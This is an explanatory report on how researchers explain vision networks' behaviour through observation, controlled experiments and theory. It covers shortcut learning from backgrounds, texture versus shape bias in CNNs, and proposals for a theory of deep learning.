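# Explaining how vision networks behave: observation, controlled experiment and theory

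## Vision networks and three ways of studying them

A vision network is a computer program that takes in or produces images and learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Vision networks sort photographs, count wildlife and generate pictures. Engineers can build one that works well without knowing how it works, so researchers have to find out afterwards why it gets one image right and another wrong.

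### Networks and how they learn

The most familiar vision network is the image classifier, which names the object in an image. Its accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe these as very large collections of simple units with connections of varying strength, called weights, between them. The first layer receives the image's pixel values. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the answer.

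The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients that characterise any such system. The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. The data are the examples. The objective is a number that measures how badly the network does on those examples. The learning rule turns that number into changes of the weights, in its basic form by

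θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the objective and η for the size of the step. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the objective gets worse fastest, so each step moves the weights a little the opposite way. The random starting weights also belong to the learning rule.

The two architectures that matter most in this report are the convolutional neural network (CNN) and the vision transformer (ViT). A CNN slides small filters over the image, applying the same filters at every position. Each filter is a grid of weights that responds to a pattern such as an edge. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern should be treated the same way wherever it appears. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which drops most of these built-in assumptions.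 A ViT cuts the image into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. At that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. The network adds a position vector to every token and puts an extra "class token", which has no patch of its own, at the front. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token draw information from every other, in proportions that the network computes from the tokens themselves. After the last layer, the classifier predicts the label from the class token.

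A ViT needs data to learn which patches are neighbours. After training on 1.3 million images, the ViTs of Dosovitskiy and colleagues scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size, but with 14 million to 300 million images they matched or outperformed them. Which architecture scores higher can therefore depend on the training data, so a difference between two trained networks may not be due to architecture.

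Vision networks also differ in their training objectives. A classifier learns from labels that people attached to images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained instead on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. One network turns the image into a vector and another does the same for the text. A batch of N pairs has N² possible matches, of which N are real. Training pulls the vectors of the real pairs together and pushes those of the other N² − N apart. CLIP's batch of 32,768 pairs gives about a billion wrong matches per step. To classify an image, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of the class names and picks the nearest. With this method, CLIP equalled the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard CNN, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the benchmark's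 1.28 million training images.

Self-supervised training uses tasks built from the images themselves, so it needs no labels or captions. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a ViT with 6.7 billion weights to give matching descriptions to different crops of one image and to fill in the descriptions of hidden patches. A diffusion model, one kind of image generator, instead learns to remove noise added to training images. It produces a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

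### Test images, embeddings and probes

A network can score perfectly on its training images by memorising them, so researchers measure accuracy on a test set of images that the network did not see in training. Both sets usually come from ImageNet. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the name refers both to a database that had reached about 32,000 categories by 2011 and to the competition benchmark drawn from it, which has 1,000. "Trained on ImageNet" nearly always refers to the benchmark. It has over a million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking and tuning a network, and 100,000 test images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Its categories are unevenly chosen, with 118 for dog breeds and only three that describe people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

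Deep networks earned their reputation on the benchmark. In 2012, a CNN named AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million of the images and then sorted 50,000 new ones into the 1,000 classes. Wichmann and Geirhos report that its five best guesses did not include the right label for 16.4% of the new images, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner, which was not a deep network.

AlexNet's test images were in-distribution, meaning they came from the same source as its training images. Images from another source or taken under other conditions are out-of-distribution, and accuracy on them can be much lower. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the difference using camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. Their classifier misclassified 19% of the animals at places it had seen in training and 41% at new places in the same region,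 where the species were the same and appeared in similar proportions. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at the new places, so the background was only part of the problem.

Many explanations concern what happens inside a network before it produces an answer. A network represents an image internally as a vector called an embedding. The standard tool for finding out what embeddings contain is the linear probe, a linear classifier that the researcher trains on them while keeping the network frozen. If a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers is enough to tell cows from sheep, the embedding contains that difference in a form that is easy to read out.

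A probe's accuracy depends on where in the network it is placed. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models and 18 datasets. Researchers usually probe the output of the final layer, but accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher elsewhere. In 65% of model-dataset pairs, the best place was in the middle of a layer, just after its nonlinear function. The vectors there generally have more entries, which give a probe more inputs and may explain some of the advantage. The researchers also chose the best place using the test results, so the gains are upper limits. Even so, a poor score from one probe is weak evidence that a network lacks the information being tested for.

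### Observation, controlled experiment and theory

Researchers explain networks through observation, controlled experiments and theory. When they observe a trained network, they measure what it does or what its activations (the outputs of its units) look like, without changing how it was made. In a controlled experiment, they change one factor and hold the others fixed, either by altering one of the four ingredients and retraining or by altering the input to a trained network. In theoretical work, they build a mathematical model of the learning or the data and derive the network's behaviour from it. The *Call for Papers* of the 2026 Workshop on Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning invites observations that could inspire theoretical models, controlled experimental settings, and minimal analytical models that explain what others have observed.

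An imaginary classifier sorts photographs of farm animals and calls every animal on grass a cow. Its test accuracy may be excellent, because most animals on grass in the test set are also cows. Observation reveals the fault when somebody sorts the errors by background and finds that the classifier labels sheep on grass as cows and fails to recognise cows on sand. Real systems have made similar errors. Beery and colleagues gave a commercial recognition service a photograph of a cow on an alpine pasture, which it labelled "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. When they gave it a cow on a beach, its five best labels included water and seashore but not cow. A feature such as grass, which predicts the label in training but fails elsewhere, is called a shortcut.

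The pattern does not yet show that grass causes the errors. Photographs of meadows may also be brighter, or show the animal from further away, and either could produce the same errors. A second factor that varies along with the suspected one is called a confound. A linear probe could show that the embedding contains information about grass, but not that the answer depends on it. Observing more networks does not help much either. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compared several versions of CLIP on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds and found that performance suffered on broadly the same classes in all of them. The paper attributes this to the classes and the dataset, which is plausible, but the models also share a training objective, which could be another explanation.

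The easiest experiment is to change the input, for example by cutting out the sheep and pasting it onto grass, sand and road. Pasting leaves traces, so the experiment needs a control. *Noise or Signal* (2020) used pasted images on both sides of the comparison and measured how far accuracy fell when the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the object's own class. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted each object back onto its own photograph and excluded every classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Li used half of the 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the most damaging way to pair eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background. On new photographs, the 14 classifiers from the other half that passed the check averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with the damaging one. Airplanes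 in front of buildings and trucks on the sea caused most of the drop.

A control can also show that an effect is smaller than it seemed. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) moved birds between land and water backgrounds in 23,176 composites and, for comparison, between two backgrounds of the same type. For three CLIP-style models in one of its set-ups, switching between land and water shifted the score only 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching between backgrounds of the same type. Much of their apparent sensitivity to land or water is therefore sensitivity to any change of background.

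Researchers can also intervene inside the network. *Context is All You Need* (2026) averaged the internal features of VGG19, an older CNN, over a handful of farm pictures, then did the same for beaches and cities. The network had misclassified a photograph of a cow on a beach, and adding the farm average to its features while subtracting the beach average corrected the error. The network still failed when the city average replaced the farm average, so subtracting the beach average was not enough by itself. The demonstration used a single image.

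All these experiments reveal what a finished network uses. To learn why it came to use grass, researchers have to retrain it. To isolate the cause, they keep the same animals in the same numbers, along with the same architecture, objective, learning rule and starting weights, and change only the backgrounds so that every species stands on grass equally often. Adding photographs of cows on beaches would be a worse test because it would also introduce new cows and new light. Both versions of the training set need several runs, because chance in the starting weights and the order of the images also affects the outcome. If the fault disappears with the new backgrounds, the link between cows and grass in the original training set caused it; otherwise, something else did.

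Holding everything else fixed in an experiment is difficult. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) retrained classifiers on images with swapped backgrounds, first a ResNet-50 and then a ViT. The ViT had slightly higher overall accuracy but slightly lower accuracy on the group of images where it did worst. These small differences cannot be attributed to the architecture alone, because the ViT was also trained, as is standard practice, with a different optimiser (the exact form of the learning rule), learning rate and schedule.

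A theory of the cow case should predict the failure, how strongly the network relies on grass given how often cows stood on grass in training, and the point at which that reliance vanishes. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) built a model of this kind for cows and camels in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Each image consists of the animal's shape, which always determines the label, and a background with the value +B or −B, which agrees with the label in a share p of the training images. The classifier is linear, so the weight it puts on the background directly measures its reliance on it.

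In the simplest version of this model, the correlation between background and label does not by itself explain why the classifier uses the background. The shape is a single number equal to the label, and the classifier that separates the two animals by the widest margin gives the background no weight for any p below 1. The reliance comes from the learning rule. In the first step, all images count about equally. A share p of them pushes the background weight up by B and the rest push it down by B, so the net push is (2p − 1)B. This is 0.9B if 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground, and zero if 50% do. Later steps reduce the background's contribution relative to the shape's, but the gradients shrink as the fit improves, so this ratio falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it means squaring t. The upper bound on the ratio also contains the factor ln(p/(1 − p)), which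 is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

Nagarajan and colleagues found another cause when they used features from real images. A linear classifier needs larger weights to separate many such images than to separate few, and training favours small weights. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the background to classify the majority of images and the shape only for the exceptions.

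They then tested the learning-rule account by retraining networks far more complicated than their model. They drew a coloured line on small photographs, in a colour that either agreed with the label or contradicted it. A control set balanced the two cases. A second, skewed set added no new images but repeated the agreeing ones until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. When the line changed at test time, a ResNet trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy than one trained on the control set, as the theory predicts. The proofs cover only linear classifiers, and the paper concludes that no single mechanism accounts for all such failures.

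### Open to inspection, hard to explain

To learn why a network confuses two animals, researchers can retrain it without images of meadows. A psychologist cannot raise the same person again without meadows. Simon and colleagues note that every weight, activation and gradient in a network can be recorded, and that the equations governing its learning are known because people wrote them. Repeating the training can also take little computing time. For *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), researchers adapted an existing network to British wildlife in about 44 minutes with all their training images and in 22 minutes with a tenth of them. Twelve runs on training sets of different sizes took 5.9 hours of graphics-processor time.

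A network is still hard to explain. Simon and colleagues say the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", because the ingredients interact nonlinearly and nobody has a simple description of natural images. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that one can always calculate every activation that leads to an answer, which predicts the answer perfectly but teaches no general principle. For the sheep on the meadow, this calculation would involve millions of multiplications, without identifying which of them relate to the grass.

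Openness helps researchers less at the largest scale. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion Instagram images and selected 1.69 billion of them for one part of the training data. A person looking at one image per second without a break would need more than fifty years to see that part. Training ran for a million steps on 256 graphics processors, and few groups could afford to repeat it with one ingredient changed. Siméoni and colleagues themselves used runs a fifth as long to test their selection of images. In those runs a linear probe on ImageNet reached 87.2% with the selected images and 84.8% with the raw pool. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the figures were 87.0% and 70.1%. Applying these results to the full run assumes that the gaps would stay as wide, and most controlled evidence on models of this size relies on a similar assumption.

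## What counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour

There are several kinds of answer to why a classifier mistakes sheep on grass for cows. A prediction states which images the classifier will get wrong. A causal explanation identifies something that would change the errors if it were different, such as the share of cows in the training images that stood on grass. A mechanistic description traces how the trained network gets from the pixels to the wrong label, including which units respond to grass and how their outputs raise the score for "cow". Researchers can have one without the others. For example, they can sort the errors by background and predict new ones without knowing the cause. They can then establish the cause by retraining on balanced backgrounds, still without knowing which units are involved.

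Wichmann and Geirhos make a similar distinction for models of human vision. A statistical model only has to map inputs to the right outputs, while a mechanistic model must also produce them through parts that are causally linked to the result. Predictions also vary in detail, and matching people's overall accuracy is much easier than matching which images they get wrong. In 2023, Wichmann and Geirhos judged deep networks to be statistical models of human vision at best, because the networks predicted well but explained little.

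An explanation of a network's mechanism can be wrong even when the observations behind it are correct. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, contains a unit that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as evidence of superposition, the idea that a network with too few units represents unrelated concepts in the same unit. Cammarata rejected that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in October 2026. Both images contain a pointed, V-shaped contour, and according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the unit also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect on it. If the unit combined unrelated concepts arbitrarily, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

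Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and calls the essay a working hypothesis, also compares architectures. The essay reports that almost no unit in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 was easy to interpret, but that 99 to 100% of units were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. The significance of this result depends on what counts as interpretable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning unit too loosely. He also worries that understanding part of what a unit does cannot guarantee a complete picture, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A stricter test is whether a description predicts when the unit will fire. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried this test on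 language models. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks fully and towards work that can help AI safety within about 18 months.

### Why observation, experiment and theory need one another

The case for combining the methods runs as follows:

1. A network's behaviour is compatible with several mechanisms, so observation alone cannot single one out.
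2. A controlled experiment isolates a cause, but only in the setting tested.
3. A theorem covers every setting that meets its assumptions and no others.
4. An explanation is therefore strongest when a theory predicts the result of an experiment that also reproduces the observed behaviour.

Two accounts of the unit for cats and cars fitted the same responses for years, which supports the claim about observation. One can object that people often want only a prediction, for which observation is enough. Scaling laws are the best example. Simon and colleagues describe how, within one family of architectures, the objective measured on new data falls as a power law in computation, data and network size. If the exponent for data were 0.1, ten times as much data would multiply the objective by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. Engineers use such laws to divide a computing budget between a larger network and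 more data, although nobody knows why the exponents have the values they do.

That is a good answer for an engineer planning the next model of the same kind, but not for one who changes the data or the architecture. No theory can yet reliably calculate the exponents from these, so the engineer has to measure them again. Similarly, the accuracy of Beery and colleagues' wildlife classifier at familiar camera sites was a poor guide to its accuracy at new ones.

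Experiments have a limit of their own, which Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, express in a form borrowed from particle physics. Suppose a researcher believes that a new component will improve a network by a certain amount. Then

observed performance = baseline + μ × expected improvement

where μ is 1 if the component works as expected and 0 if it does nothing. The baseline and the improvement both vary with the dataset, the optimiser, the starting weights and other choices, which physicists call nuisance parameters. Unless the researcher has measured how much they vary, a wide range of values of μ fits the result, often including 0. Forde and Paganini think it plausible that many papers claiming record performance could not have detected the improvements they reported.

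If results vary that much between settings, small experiments may be a poor guide to large models. Sometimes they are. The step size η is a case where the small experiment misled until theorists found the reason. In a transformer with the usual settings, the best step size shrinks as the layers get wider, so a value tuned on a narrow network is wrong for a wide one. Theorists wrote the step size as

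η = η₀ · widthᶜ

and asked how to choose exponents such as c so that the network's internal features keep changing during training even at infinite width. With the right exponents, the best η₀ stayed nearly constant across widths in transformers trained on text. Engineers can now tune a small model and carry the setting over to a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully account for this success, because it concerns the infinite limit and real networks are far from it. For most other findings there is no such rule, and researchers have to test transfer case by case.

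A theorem can cover networks that nobody has trained, but its assumptions may exclude the ones that people use. The best-known example concerns very wide networks. If the starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, each weight moves so little during training that a linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀ describes the network:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f is the network's output for the image x, and ∇f measures how much that output changes with a small change in each weight. For some objectives, theorists can then calculate what the trained network will compute and predict its test error accurately. However, the internal features of such a network hardly change from their random starting values. Most networks in use do learn features, and the linear theory often overestimates how many examples they need.

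Simon and colleagues illustrate where the linear theory stops applying with an experiment reproduced from earlier work. A network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate one with only three. When its output was multiplied by 30, the objective fell while the weights barely moved, as the linear theory requires. When the output was multiplied by 0.1 instead, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three units, so the theory no longer applied.

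A theory can be useful even if it makes an unrealistic assumption. The ideal gas law, for example, comes from a limit of infinitely many particles and still describes real gases. Many theorists believe that practical networks similarly approximate infinite ones, which Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis. Nobody has proved it, and it would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that networks could not get in any other way.

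A more troubling objection is that theorists usually know the result before they start, so they can try simplified models until one reproduces it. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence for the theory. A better test uses measurements that were not used to build the theory, preferably ones for which it predicts a number without adjustable parameters.

Work on the "edge of stability" comes close to this. Researchers trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using the whole training set at every step. They tracked the sharpness λ, the largest curvature of the objective at the current weights. It rose for a while and then hovered near 2/η. That value follows from a short calculation. Along a direction with curvature λ, the objective looks like ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is λx, so one step takes x to

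x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If λ exceeds 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and ends further away than it began. In runs with different step sizes, λ levelled off near each run's own value of 2/η. Later theoretical work explained that training does not then break down because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers λ again.

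Observation, experiment and theory give the same number here. This match covers only part of the behaviour, since nobody has a quantitative account of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. It also concerns the training process and can't be used to predict which animals the finished classifier will confuse.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see results of this sort as the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe how weights move during training much as mechanics describes how bodies move under forces, and it would deal mainly in averages over many weights and images. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

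- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, among them deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function.
- Limits such as infinite width make very large networks tractable.
- Simple empirical laws, including scaling laws and the edge of stability, describe overall quantities.
- Theorists can separate the effect of settings such as the step size from the rest of training.
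- Different systems often behave alike. CNNs and vision transformers, for instance, perform similarly when their computing budgets, data and training recipes match.

The evidence for common behaviour is the least settled. Networks trained on different data or for different tasks often develop similar embeddings, but Simon and colleagues note that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence, because two networks can reach it in different ways.

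They also set seven requirements. The theory should be fundamental, starting from the equations of training and eventually deriving any assumption about the trained weights. It should be mathematical, and predictive enough for simple, repeatable experiments to check. It should be comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights, but at a coarse resolution, because a theory that reproduced every detail would be useless. It should also be intuitive, and useful for tasks such as designing datasets, which could help with the problem of cows on grass. Finally, it should be humble, with explicit limits. Different existing results meet some of these requirements, but no existing theory meets them all.

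Sceptics point out that researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them give quick feedback, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. Sceptics also object that theorists understand only systems far simpler than the models people use. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories already help with large models, for example by allowing step sizes to be transferred to them from smaller ones. This is a fair defence of theoretical work, but it leaves open whether the partial theories will ever combine into one.

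Other critics say the field lacks a theory of the data, and Simon and colleagues agree that it needs one alongside a theory of learning. Vision research is far from having one. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. A related objection is that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to capture what matters about a model's behaviour. Simon and colleagues accept that several levels of study are necessary. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the search for mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. Learning mechanics would be quantitative but could not by itself establish what a unit means. That question belongs to the search for mechanisms, which remains largely qualitative.

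The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved in breakthroughs during a transitional period. Their argument from oversight does not depend on this forecast, because people who want to supervise AI systems need a theory they can follow, even if AI discovers it.

### Ad hoc hypotheses and broad theories

A theory can be mathematical and fit its data closely yet explain nothing. Jeffares and van der Schaar invented one to show this. They rounded a network's weights to whole numbers, counted the primes among them, and found that the count tracked test performance in two well-known puzzles, double descent and grokking. The pattern held when they averaged over ten random starts. One could make the theory sound plausible by positing hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data.

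The correlation is due to a confound, the size of the weights. In the grokking experiment, nearly all weights start so close to zero that they round to a non-prime, since neither 0 nor 1 is prime. They grow later in training, when test accuracy also rises. In the double descent experiment, larger networks also have more weights to count. A simple intervention would reveal the flaw in the prime theory for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten can change the number of primes without changing the network's answers.

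Jeffares and van der Schaar call such an account a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, meaning one fitted to a single phenomenon after the fact, with no reliable consequences elsewhere. A broad explanatory theory concerns a general aspect of deep learning, such as how performance changes with size, and researchers can use surprising phenomena to refine or refute it. They admit that deciding where an explanation falls between the two takes some judgement. Removing the confound is not enough to make an explanation broad, because the growth of the weights might correctly explain both curves and still explain little about other networks.

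Jeffares and van der Schaar apply the distinction to three phenomena whose founding papers had 7,272 citations between them by June 2025. In one of these, double descent, the test error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of weights grows. This contradicts the textbook picture, in which a larger network first improves and then gets worse as it starts to memorise its training data. They point out that suitable regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting) removes the effect, and that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers, although researchers have found an unexpected form of it in image generators. They think its main value was to make researchers reconsider what memorisation and model complexity mean.

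In grokking, a network labels its training data perfectly early on but reaches similar accuracy on new data only much later. This happens mostly on small sets of algorithmic problems, such as arithmetic, and weakens as the dataset grows. Researchers had to start training from greatly enlarged weights to produce it with other kinds of data. Grokking still led researchers to look for measures that reveal steady progress behind a sudden jump in accuracy.

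The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller one that could match its accuracy if trained alone. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept the evidence for it. But the standard way to find the small network is to train the large one first, remove the less important weights, and return the rest to their starting values, so this saves no training. The idea still influenced methods for compressing and adapting networks. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed it with a colleague, has said that people should no longer treat lottery tickets as a research area, though the work holds lessons for how to do science.

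These verdicts concern practical value as well as truth, but an explanation with no application can still be correct, as with lottery tickets. It is more useful to judge explanations by whether they predict anything beyond the setting that produced them. Jeffares and van der Schaar limit their criticism to curiosities that seldom arise in practice. They allow that even a narrow explanation may be worth having when it concerns a failure in a working system. Wildlife classifiers that fail at new camera sites are an example.

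### Three tests for an explanation

An explanation of a vision network's behaviour should first exclude the most plausible confound. Researchers have to name that confound, then either hold it fixed or vary it alone and measure how much of the effect it produces. Jeffares and van der Schaar's checklist includes the choice of metric, the size of the initial weights and overfitting. For images, other possible confounds are brightness, object size and traces left by editing. Excluding one confound leaves others possible, so the strength of the result depends on how plausible the excluded confound was.

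An explanation should also make a quantitative prediction, which the researcher fixes before seeing the measurements that test it. If accuracy can only rise or fall, a theory that predicts the direction has a fair chance of being right by luck. A theory that predicts the size of the change, or how it varies with some quantity such as the share of cows on grass, is much less likely to be right by luck. Forde and Paganini accept "explorimentation", or poking around to see what happens, as a way to find hypotheses, but want researchers to state those hypotheses before the decisive experiment. They recommend registered reports, for which reviewers approve the plan beforehand and journals publish the outcome either way. In a study of 127 such reports from biomedicine and psychology, 61% had negative results.

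Finally, the explanation should transfer to large pretrained models such as CLIP or DINOv3. Few groups can retrain these, so researchers usually have to alter the input images or adapt the finished model with a little more training. Such experiments can show that the same behaviour occurs and responds to the same changes, but not that it arose from the same cause in the original training. An explanation that fails to transfer may still be true of small networks, but its scope is narrower.

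Nagarajan and colleagues' account of cows and camels handles confounds well, because they changed only the proportions of each kind of training image. The theory predicted whether the retrained ResNet's accuracy would rise or fall, but not by how much. It is not yet known whether the same effect of the learning rule explains the background errors of a model like CLIP.

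## Texture and shape: preferring a cue versus relying on it

A network can identify a cow from the grass around it, but the animal's outline or the texture of its coat may also be enough. Researchers long assumed that CNNs mainly use shape, combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. But CNNs could still classify images after scrambling had destroyed the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lose the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested the two possibilities against each other and concluded that CNNs favour texture. Other researchers have since changed the images, the scoring and eventually the question, and their results do not all agree.

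### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first tested recognition by removing cues from images. They collected 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. People and CNNs recognised nearly all of them. When only a black silhouette remained, the CNNs did much worse than the people, and the gap was wider still for edge drawings. The CNNs may have done worse because they relied on texture, but this experiment can't isolate that cause. They had trained on photographs, so silhouettes and drawings were unfamiliar to them in many ways besides lacking texture.

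The researchers therefore made images that contain both cues, with shape indicating one category and texture another. They chose 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects often showed many copies packed together, such as rows of bottles. They then used an algorithm called style transfer to combine an object with a texture. It adjusts an image until its features in a CNN resemble those of the object picture, while the statistics of those features over the whole image resemble those of the texture picture. The result might be a cat with the wrinkled skin of an elephant.

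Pairing 16 shapes with 16 textures gives 256 combinations, and five images of each made 1,280. The analysis left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. All four CNNs in the test classified every source picture correctly on its own.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. For the CNNs, the researchers translated the 1,000 ImageNet labels into the same 16 categories. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

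shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. A new group of people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shape and click on the texture.

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose a model sees 1,000 images and gives the shape label for 80, the texture label for 20 and an unrelated label for the other 900. Its shape bias is 80/(80 + 20) = 0.8, even though it is wrong on 90% of the images. A model that gives the shape label for 800 images and the texture label for 200 also scores 0.8. The score can rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. If a model gives 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers, its shape bias is 0.25. If 400 of those texture answers change to unrelated labels, its shape bias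 rises to 0.5.

### Training data, objective and architecture

A low shape bias could come from the CNN architecture or from the training images. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues kept the architecture and changed the images. They used style transfer to render every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its local texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these stylised images, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% instead of 22%. The training and test images were made with different style-transfer algorithms, so the increase is less likely to come from the network learning one algorithm's artefacts.

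They also checked that the repainting had removed the useful texture, using BagNets, which are variants of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ordinary images but only 10.0% of stylised ones, even after training on the stylised images.

The experiment shows that a ResNet-50's architecture does not force it to follow texture. It is less clear how much the network learned from the stylised images alone, because it started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet. Its accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 76.1% to 60.2%.

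Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the cause of texture bias within ordinary training in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so CNNs can learn overall shape when the labels require it.

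One suspect was augmentation, the random changes that engineers make to training images so that a network does not see exactly the same picture every time. Standard training shows the network random crops that can be as small as 8% of the image. Such a crop may contain plenty of fur and no outline. Replacing random crops with central ones raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues then combined larger crops with colour distortion, blur and noise, and also reported how often each network gave the shape label and the texture label:

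| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape label | Texture label | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image as well | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger augmentation and longer training as well | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

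The network in the last row gives the shape label more than three times as often as the one in the first row, so the higher ratio reflects a real gain.

Changes to the architecture did much less. Replacing all the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with a local form of attention lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Changes to the training objective had somewhat larger effects, but shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise because a network gives fewer texture labels, even if it gives hardly any more shape labels. A ResNet-50 trained to predict how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for an ordinary classifier. Nearly all of this difference came from giving the texture label less often (29.8% of images instead of 48.2%), since it gave the shape label about as often (14.2% instead of 13.5%).

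Another self-supervised method, SimCLR, reached 37.0%. An ordinary classifier with SimCLR's augmentation reached 40.4%, which suggests that the augmentation mattered more than the objective. These controls provide good evidence that training data and their augmentation drive the bias, at least for CNNs of that period.

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether texture-biased networks still contain shape information. They trained linear probes on the frozen features of the last convolutional layer, using the cue-conflict images. In ResNet-50, the probes identified the shape for 66.2% of images and the texture for 80.9%. In AlexNet, they identified the shape for 77.9% and the texture for 65.6%. Chance accuracy is 6.25%. A network that labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" may therefore still encode the cat's shape.

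### Problems with the images and the score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the cue-conflict images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures, so the human preference for shape partly reflects which cues people could recognise. An observer with no preference, who named each cue in proportion to these success rates, would have a shape bias of 0.78/(0.78 + 0.42) = 65% instead of 50%. This is still far below the human shape bias of 95.9%, so the difference in how easily people recognise the two cues probably does not explain the whole result.

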